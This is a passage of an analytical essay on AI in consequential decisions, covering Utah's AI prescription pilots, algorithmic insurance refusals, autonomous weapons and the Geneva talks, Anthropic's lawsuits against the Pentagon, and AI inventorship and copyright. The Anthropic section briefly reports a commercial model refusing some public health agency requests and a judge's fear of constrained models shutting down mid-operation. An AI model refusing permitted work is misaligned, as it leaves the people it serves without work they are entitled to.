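In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal, which will no longer be the case once the second phase begins.

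Utah could waive only its own rules. Federal law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

It is also unclear who would be liable for a harmful renewal. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under the contract, a doctor can be the named prescriber without dealing with the patient, and the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors for that alone. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service disclaim liability, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello. She told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026),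 that courts have not yet decided whether such a company is responsible as a doctor would be. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but such insurance normally pays only if the company is liable, so a court may first have to decide whether the disclaimer is valid.

Utah has since gone further by letting AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot by Nolla Health. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne.

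### Refusals of insurance cover

An insurer usually reviews a treatment after a doctor has recommended it, and the dispute is about who pays. *California SB 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may decide that care is unnecessary, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

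The ban does not explicitly cover approvals, but the requirement for a professional's decision could be read to include them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) describes the law as limiting the use of AI to approve as well as deny treatment. In practice, patients have no reason to complain when their insurer agrees to pay.

One argument for the bill, published by the office of its sponsor, Senator Becker, was that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs. Whether that is true depends on what the algorithm can do and what records it receives. A program that processes the whole file may take account of more of the patient's history than a reviewer who has two minutes to read it.

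Other states have adopted similar rules, but their wording differs in important ways. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. Nebraska has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal since January 2026, which leaves them the same loophole as the word "solely" in Article 22. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal on medical grounds and use independent judgement.

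Having a doctor decide a claim does not guarantee that the claim gets careful attention. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, licensed doctors signed those refusals but exercised almost none of the judgement that laws like California's are meant to secure.

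A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the federal health cover mostly for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth breached their policies by using the program to refuse care, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

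The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appeals succeed but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. The figures suggest that a right to appeal protects few patients, which is a reason to require proper review before an insurer refuses cover. They are much weaker evidence that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

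The surviving claims depend on a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains. A victory for the plaintiffs would enforce that promise without establishing a general right to a human decision, and an insurer could drop it from its next policy. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs propose a more ambitious measure of damages, arguing that members overpaid for their plans because of the company's conduct. This would give a monetary value to the promised human decision even for members who never had a claim refused.

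Medicare has also begun using AI to review requests in its traditional programme, where the government insures patients directly. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model started in six states in January 2026. Technology companies screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, and only a licensed clinician may refuse one. But the companies receive a share of the spending they avert, so the clinician works for a firm that earns more when requests are refused. Paying the firm a fixed fee per review would address this incentive more directly than requiring a clinician to make the refusals.

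### When approval is the harmful mistake

Stricter rules for refusals than for approvals make sense when an approval gives someone what they want at little risk to anyone. A wrong approval only costs the insurer money, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may go without treatment, so she needs someone who can hear her objection and change the decision.

The argument is weaker for drugs. Utah's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the program renews it for a woman who has developed a bleeding ulcer and doesn't know it. She asked for the renewal, so she will not contest it, and the mistake may go unnoticed until she is in hospital. A refusal can be just as dangerous, because a patient may have a stroke without the drug. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions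 to get patients in for check-ups, so even a correct renewal can lead to a missed check-up.

A better reason to start with renewals is that a clinician has already chosen the drug for the patient. Nolla's first prescriptions lack that protection, so their safety depends instead on the low risk of acne creams.

When a budget is fixed, approving one person can mean refusing another. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software that ranks households for humanitarian aid and proposes which to help within the budget. The software "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. Staff can veto its proposals, change how it weights the criteria and see why it ranked a household where it did.

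Suppose a program ranks 5,000 families in a queue and there is money for 1,000. If staff start at the top and approve nearly everyone until the money runs out, almost 4,000 families get nothing and nobody has read their files. The program's ranking has determined that outcome, even though the program rejected none of them. This is a realistic worry, because humanitarian appeals in 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. Staff could reduce the problem by also reading a random sample of files from further down the queue.

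Nowak argues that aid agencies cannot set priorities on this scale by hand, and the alternatives to machine ranking make many mistakes. In Togo, a programme that ranked households using mobile phone data missed 53% of those it was meant to reach, while the government's options for selecting households by area would have missed 55–67%. Nowak's program has so far been trained only on an invented population, so its results do not show whether it would do better.

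### Whether insisting on a doctor can be wrong

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in Science in October, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs.

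If the same gap existed in emergency departments, the system would correctly diagnose 33 more patients in every 100. Letting the doctor's opinion prevail would then deny many people the better decision that Coglianese thinks they should be able to demand.

But a simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom, hide her drinking or look much sicker than her test results suggest. The journal chooses cases that are instructive, so they are a poor test of how often a system would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people. Very hard cases would also normally go to specialists, not generalists. The size of the advantage in a real hospital is therefore uncertain, but these gaps are no reason to assume that doctors would perform better.

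Evidence from real patients supports a more modest use of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Radiologists still read the scans, so the trial supports using AI to assist them rather than replace them. It also weakens the case for requiring two unaided readers merely because that has been the standard.

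A patient who wants a doctor's diagnosis should be free to turn down a more accurate one from a machine, because she bears most of the risk. A law that requires a doctor's decision for everybody is harder to justify, because it imposes that risk on people who would choose the machine and can leave some of them with neither. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, so without the program patients may face a long wait. The case for requiring a doctor's decision is reasonable while most evidence comes from simulations, but it will weaken if trials in ordinary care also show that machines are more accurate. Patients would still need people to examine them, explain the options and take responsibility for their care, but none of this requires a doctor to have the final word on the diagnosis.

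### Choices that depend on the patient's values

The decision to resuscitate a dying patient depends partly on what she values, so more accurate diagnosis does not settle it. If she can no longer speak for herself, a relative often has to say what she would have wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that such proxies are wrong in about a third of cases.

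Sim and colleagues built a prototype on GPT-4o and asked 15 people in Singapore, all over 40, to train it as their proxy. The participants said whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. They agreed with the program 86.7% of the time, which is 65 of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five.

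This looks better than the record of human proxies, but the comparison is unfair to relatives because the participants had only just told the program what they wanted, while a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. The scenarios were also imaginary, and people can change their minds when they become ill. Some of the agreement may have been easy to achieve because many people would accept resuscitation during a treatable infection and decline it near death.

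Some participants wanted the program to help them work out their own preferences or to teach them about the choices ahead. Others wanted it to defend their wishes if their family disagreed, or to act as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Without a program, a court-appointed stranger may decide for them, and that stranger has less information about their wishes than the program does.

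A rule that lets machines approve treatment but not refuse it would not help here, because resuscitating a patient who wanted to die in peace wrongs her, as does letting her die when she wanted every chance to live. The patient could give the program some authority by appointing it while she can still correct its answers. She could also name a person to check whether her circumstances have changed in ways she never discussed with it.

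## Weapons that select and attack targets

Unlike a program used to speak for a dying patient, an autonomous weapon is used against the people it kills, who never agreed to its use and cannot appeal.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

UN guidance, as Jurist summarises it, defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The definition covers any weapon that does this, including those without modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but the drone selects the particular radar to attack.

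A language model that reads thousands of intelligence reports and ranks possible targets is decision support, rather than a weapon that selects and attacks targets, as long as an officer decides whether to attack. The US military describes its use of AI in the conflict with Iran as decision support, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Human approval means little if the officer barely reviews the target. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant marked by a program called Lavender before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the report was accurate, a program was in effect selecting people to kill, although no weapon involved met the UN definition. American bail judges showed little sign of deferring to risk scores,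 but they were not under pressure to approve a steady supply of targets.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly take the blame for their crimes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if somebody is responsible for each wrongful death.
2. The programmer is not to blame if she warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to act in ways she could not foresee.
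3. The commander is not to blame for a choice of target that he neither made nor controlled.
4. The weapon cannot take the blame either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The third step is the most doubtful. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley and it hits a school bus. If he knew that the drone mistook one bus in fifty for a tank, and that there was a school nearby, he chose to run that risk and can be held responsible. If thorough tests had found no such fault and he had good reason to think the valley was empty, perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same is true when an artillery shell hits a house because of a hidden defect, and few people conclude from this that using artillery is always wrong.

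Sparrow anticipated this reply and objected that it treats the weapon as merely an unreliable tool. He argued that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. His argument has some force for a future machine that reasons about its mission and changes its plan, but little for a Harpy over an empty desert.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested in 2016 that armies could treat such weapons as engineers treat bridges. Someone would set a tolerable failure rate in advance and be accountable for it, but a death within that rate might be nobody's fault. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people beneath a drone usually have no say in the failure rate its owner tolerates, whereas those who cross a bridge usually live under the government that regulates it.

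### Killing for reasons, and dignity

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, also philosophers, gave an argument in 2015 that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They imagined a soldier who obeys every law of war but is unmoved by the harm he does, and another who enlists because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would object to sending either into battle, even if they attacked only lawful targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser infer that it matters why someone kills, and argue that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons because it does not act for reasons at all.

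Afrouzi's case against AI judges has the same structure and is open to the same doubt about the claim that no machine could ever act on reasons. In war the argument faces a further difficulty, because a cruise missile has no reasons either, and the people who launch it supply them. A commander who sends an autonomous drone against an invading tank column also has a reason for the attack, though not for choosing one tank over another. The argument therefore applies best where the choice of target is itself a serious moral question, as when the weapon must tell a fighter from a farmer. Purves and his colleagues also accept that saving enough lives could outweigh the lack of reasons.

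In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds of human dignity. On this view, a person whom a machine selects and kills is treated as an entry in a data set, because no human considered whether that particular person should die.

However, a pilot who bombs a barracks doesn't consider the people inside it one by one, and a soldier can look a prisoner in the face and still shoot him out of hatred. If dignity required individual consideration, it would rule out most of modern warfare. The narrower argument that delegating the decision removes the possibility of mercy is more persuasive. George Orwell described how, in the Spanish Civil War, he declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although the law allowed him to fire. A weapon that fires whenever the law allows would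 have killed the man. But delegation also removes the possibility of murder out of rage, and whether such murder or mercy is more common in war is a question of fact.

### Arkin's reply

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It would not act out of fear or revenge, and it could also record what the soldiers beside it do. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against rules derived from the laws of war and blocks any that breaks them.

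The survey shows that the human standard is low, but not that machines can meet it. The laws of war require attackers to judge whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Opponents will also try to deceive the weapon, so good performance in tests may not last. Arkin himself accepted that armies should wait to use such weapons until machines do better than people.

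He may also have chosen the wrong comparison. An autonomous weapon has to perform better than a remote drone pilot, rather than a frightened 19-year-old soldier at a checkpoint. The pilot, at a base thousands of miles away, doesn't need to shoot first to stay alive and can use the same sensors as a robot.

If machines reach that level, Arkin's argument conflicts with Sparrow's. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill ten civilians and a court would convict one soldier, while machines would wrongly kill four and nobody would be to blame. Sparrow's argument supports sending the soldiers, but the six civilians who would survive only if machines were sent have a much stronger reason to prefer the machines. Responsibility matters partly because it deters wrongful killing, and it is hard to justify extra deaths for its sake.

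### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed creating one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that the rest support.

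They agreed instead that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward".

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

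Russia is right that existing law applies. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. But these duties require judgements about particular circumstances, which can change after a person has activated the weapon. A commander can judge the danger to civilians in one valley over the next hour, but nobody can judge it for a whole province over the next month. Existing law does not specify where the limit lies between these cases, and this is the best argument for a new rule.

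The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged states during the conference to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Afterwards it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if a human could step in and if there were limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on the presence of civilians.

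### Two standards of human control

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". American officials say the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise it without manual control by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

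Meaningful human control is usually a stricter standard, but its supporters disagree about what it requires. Some require a person to approve each target. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed instead that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge, and that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and her own responsibility for it. A weapon could in principle meet these conditions without anyone watching it.

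The table applies the standards to three hypothetical weapons. The column for meaningful human control uses a common interpretation of the term, which requires a person to know enough about the likely targets and surroundings to judge the attack.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | US directive | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Allowed | Allowed, generally without the special senior review | Allowed with limits |
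| A drone that hunts radars in an empty desert for one hour | Probably allowed | Allowed after testing and any required review | Probably allowed with limits |
| A drone that searches a city for three days and attacks anyone it classifies as a fighter | Forbidden | Not forbidden as a type, but it would need senior approval and would have to comply with the laws of war | Forbidden, because it targets people |

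The American standard therefore regulates how the military makes its decision and rules out no kind of weapon in advance. This flexibility is useful because a rule requiring approval of each target could stop the ship's gun from firing in time. But the government that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate, and it can revise the directive.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area where some rival powers have agreed on a limit. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises, and neither provides for inspections.

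The three-country pledge covers informing a decision as well as making it, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A president could therefore satisfy the Biden-Xi statement while relying on a warning that no person had checked. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, made such a check in September 1983, when a warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more.

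The case for leaving nuclear launch decisions to a human holds even if people are no more accurate than machines. A mistaken launch could kill millions and nobody could reverse it, whereas a country with missiles hidden in submarines can usually wait without losing its ability to retaliate. The argument for automation is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they die feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Reducing that pressure was one purpose of the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, but submarines offer much the same reassurance without giving the choice to a machine.

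### Anthropic v Department of War

While diplomats negotiated, the American company Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. It has supplied its language model Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

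The restrictions were only promises, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter the model or switch it off once the military had installed it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The immediate dispute was therefore less about a planned weapon than about who could set the terms for the military's use of Claude.

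On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from any business with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits in two courts.

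Judge Rita Lin decided the first on 27 August in California. She gave summary judgment, a ruling without a trial where the important facts are not in dispute, and Anthropic won most of its claims:

- The government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
- It had given Anthropic no notice or chance to answer beforehand, which violated due process.
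- The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not one.
- Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures, as the statute requires.

She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The evidence against the government was strong. The official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the Pentagon's lawyers later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close", which suggests that the official did not suspect the company of sabotage.

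Lin did not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Anthropic was right to refuse. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling protects a company that refuses and publicly explains why, but it does not stop the military from building the weapon with another company's model.

### The second case

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers those who may "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as referring to the company's conduct, whatever its motive. The majority also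 rejected the free speech and due process claims.

Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the statute covers.

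Katsas's concern has some basis. A model's training can lead it to refuse a task even if its maker has no access to the model, and in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency. An army can't renegotiate a contract during a battle. But the risk of refusal is a reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one, and the California court found that the Pentagon already tested each version before using it. On the majority's reading, a supplier could count as a security risk for openly enforcing an ordinary licence.

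Neither case is over. The government appealed against Lin's March order temporarily blocking its actions, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Her August judgment remained in effect after that ruling because each court was reviewing a separate designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the second case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that they would probably agree, since the full court has reversed several rulings in the government's favour since 2018. The Washington court did not rule on whether autonomous weapons are lawful either.

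### A company, a government or a treaty

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argues that officials accountable to the American people should set the terms of war, and that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve missions one by one, but a poor one against letting it decline to sell its product for a stated use. AFPI accepts that a company may refuse the government's business.

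A maker is also well placed to judge whether its product is ready. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it judged that its product was not ready for that use. This does not usurp military authority, any more than a manufacturer does by saying its parachutes are unsafe above a certain weight. The objection to mass surveillance is different because it rests partly on a view about what a democracy should do to its citizens, and a company has no special authority on that question.

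A government can also easily avoid one company's limit by turning to another supplier. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. One supplier's refusal can delay a weapon and publicise a danger, but it cannot keep a decision with people once another supplier accepts the work.

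A government can bind all its suppliers at once, but terms that permit "all lawful uses" restrict the military only as far as the law does. In the United States, the most specific rule is the Pentagon's own directive. Congress could replace it with a statute that the defence secretary could not change. Even then, the people the weapons target would not be among the voters who hold Congress to account.

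Only a treaty would also bind rival armies, which addresses the fear that a country that limits its own weapons will fall behind. States that want a treaty can negotiate one without waiting for consensus in Geneva, as a group of them did in 1997 when they left the same forum and agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. Inspectors can count mines, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a software setting. A treaty might therefore have to require armies to record who authorised each attack and let outsiders examine the records.

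## Inventions, works and proofs made by machines

Patent and copyright law doesn't forbid using a program to design a lamp or paint a picture, but it may not protect the result. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years, and copyright gives authors control over copying for much longer. If a machine's output qualifies for neither, anyone may copy it.

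### Stephen Thaler's patent applications

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested around the world whether a machine can be named as the inventor on a patent. In autumn 2018 he applied for British patents on a new kind of food container and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He told the patent office that he had invented neither. He said his AI system, DABUS, had devised both on its own, and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS.

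American law defines an inventor as an "individual" who invented or discovered something. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against Thaler in August 2022. The extracts in Borel's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) show that the court relied on a Supreme Court precedent that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise. The court found no such indication in the patent statute, so it saw no need to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

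The British statute calls the inventor the "actual deviser" of the invention, which leaves more room for argument. The UK Supreme Court still ruled against Thaler unanimously in December 2023. Lord Kitchin (2023), in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, reasoned as follows:

1. The patent office may grant a patent to the inventor, to someone with a prior legal claim to the invention, such as the inventor's employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person".
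2. Each of these routes starts with an inventor who is a natural person, and DABUS is not a person of any kind.
3. DABUS therefore had no right to pass on, and owning the machine did not give Thaler a right of his own.

One judge in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss, accepted that DABUS was not an inventor but would have let the applications proceed. He thought that Thaler only had to say honestly who he believed had devised the inventions, and that Thaler had done so.

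The British courts accepted Thaler's account that DABUS had worked alone, without investigating whether it was true, and decided what followed from it. Kitchin added that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool", the outcome "might well have been different". In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and said he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Whether Thaler could patent the container could therefore depend on whom he named as the inventor.

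### An image with no human author

Thaler lost on copyright too. In 2019 he tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions imply about authors. Authors can own property, their copyright normally lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years, and their widows and children can inherit some of their rights. People who write a joint work must intend to combine their contributions. None of this makes sense for a machine, and wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The court relied on these provisions taken together and conceded that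 no single one is essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyright, although the law barred them from owning it.

Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of what its employees create. The court replied that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author", which transfers rights in a work that a human created first.

This is a convincing reading of a statute from 1976, but it is little help in deciding whether machines' works deserve protection today. A commission that Congress had set up to study the subject reported in 1978 that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, and did only what people directed it to do. That is a poor description of a system that produces a picture nobody planned. The court left Congress to decide whether to change the law.

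The US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not prevent the justices from considering human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). The appeals court left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not give copyright to machine-made works by an ordinary statute.

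### How much a person has to contribute

Few applicants follow Thaler in disclaiming any part in the work. For everyone else, the outcome depends on how much they did themselves.

For patents, the test of inventorship is conception, which means having formed "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) applies this test whether or not the inventor used AI, which it compares to laboratory equipment. The guidance gives no examples, but two hypothetical cases show roughly where the line falls. A chemist who works out which molecule should block an enzyme, draws its structure, and has a program calculate how to make it cheaply is the inventor. A manager who asks a program for any molecule that blocks the enzyme and files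 the first answer without understanding it is not an inventor, because he had only a goal.

The outcome is less clear if the chemist asks the manager's question, reads fifty answers, and realises why one of them would work. She has the complete idea in her mind when she applies, but it came from the program. If a colleague had given it to her, the colleague would be the inventor. In its February 2024 guidance, the office doubted that merely recognising a good output was enough. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and its new guidance says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. This seems more favourable to her, but she must still have conceived the invention.

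Rich and Borella (2025) explain that both versions interpret the same case law, and that the office now tells its examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. The guidance does not bind the courts, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), so the chemist could get her patent and lose it years later when she tries to enforce it.

Copyright can protect some parts of a work and not others. The U.S. Copyright Office protected the human-created text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). The office now holds that people can own what they add by selecting, arranging or modifying AI output, but that prompts alone are not enough, because with current tools they give too little control over the result (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial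 Intelligence, Part 2*, 2025).

The artist Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. He used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the program Midjourney, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, and refused registration when he would not. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. The court allowed copyright in that photograph, a portrait of Oscar Wilde, because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light.

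The number of prompts doesn't help Allen's case much, since American copyright depends on originality rather than effort. His comparison with a camera is a stronger argument, although the photographer who took Oscar Wilde's portrait decided what would be in the picture, whereas the same prompt can produce countless different images. A street photographer doesn't control who walks past either, but she gets copyright for choosing the moment and the frame. Allen made a similar choice if he rejected hundreds of images and kept one. In July 2026 he was still asking the court to overturn the refusal, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

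### Whether a machine's results need a reward

The main argument for refusing these rights is that they exist to encourage people. They make everyone else pay more or do without, which is worthwhile only if the public gets something it would not otherwise get. The D.C. Circuit noted that machines do not respond to economic incentives. If a program will produce a thousand designs overnight whether or not anyone can own them, protecting them gains the public little. A company could also patent thousands of small variations and block rivals who reached the same ideas independently.

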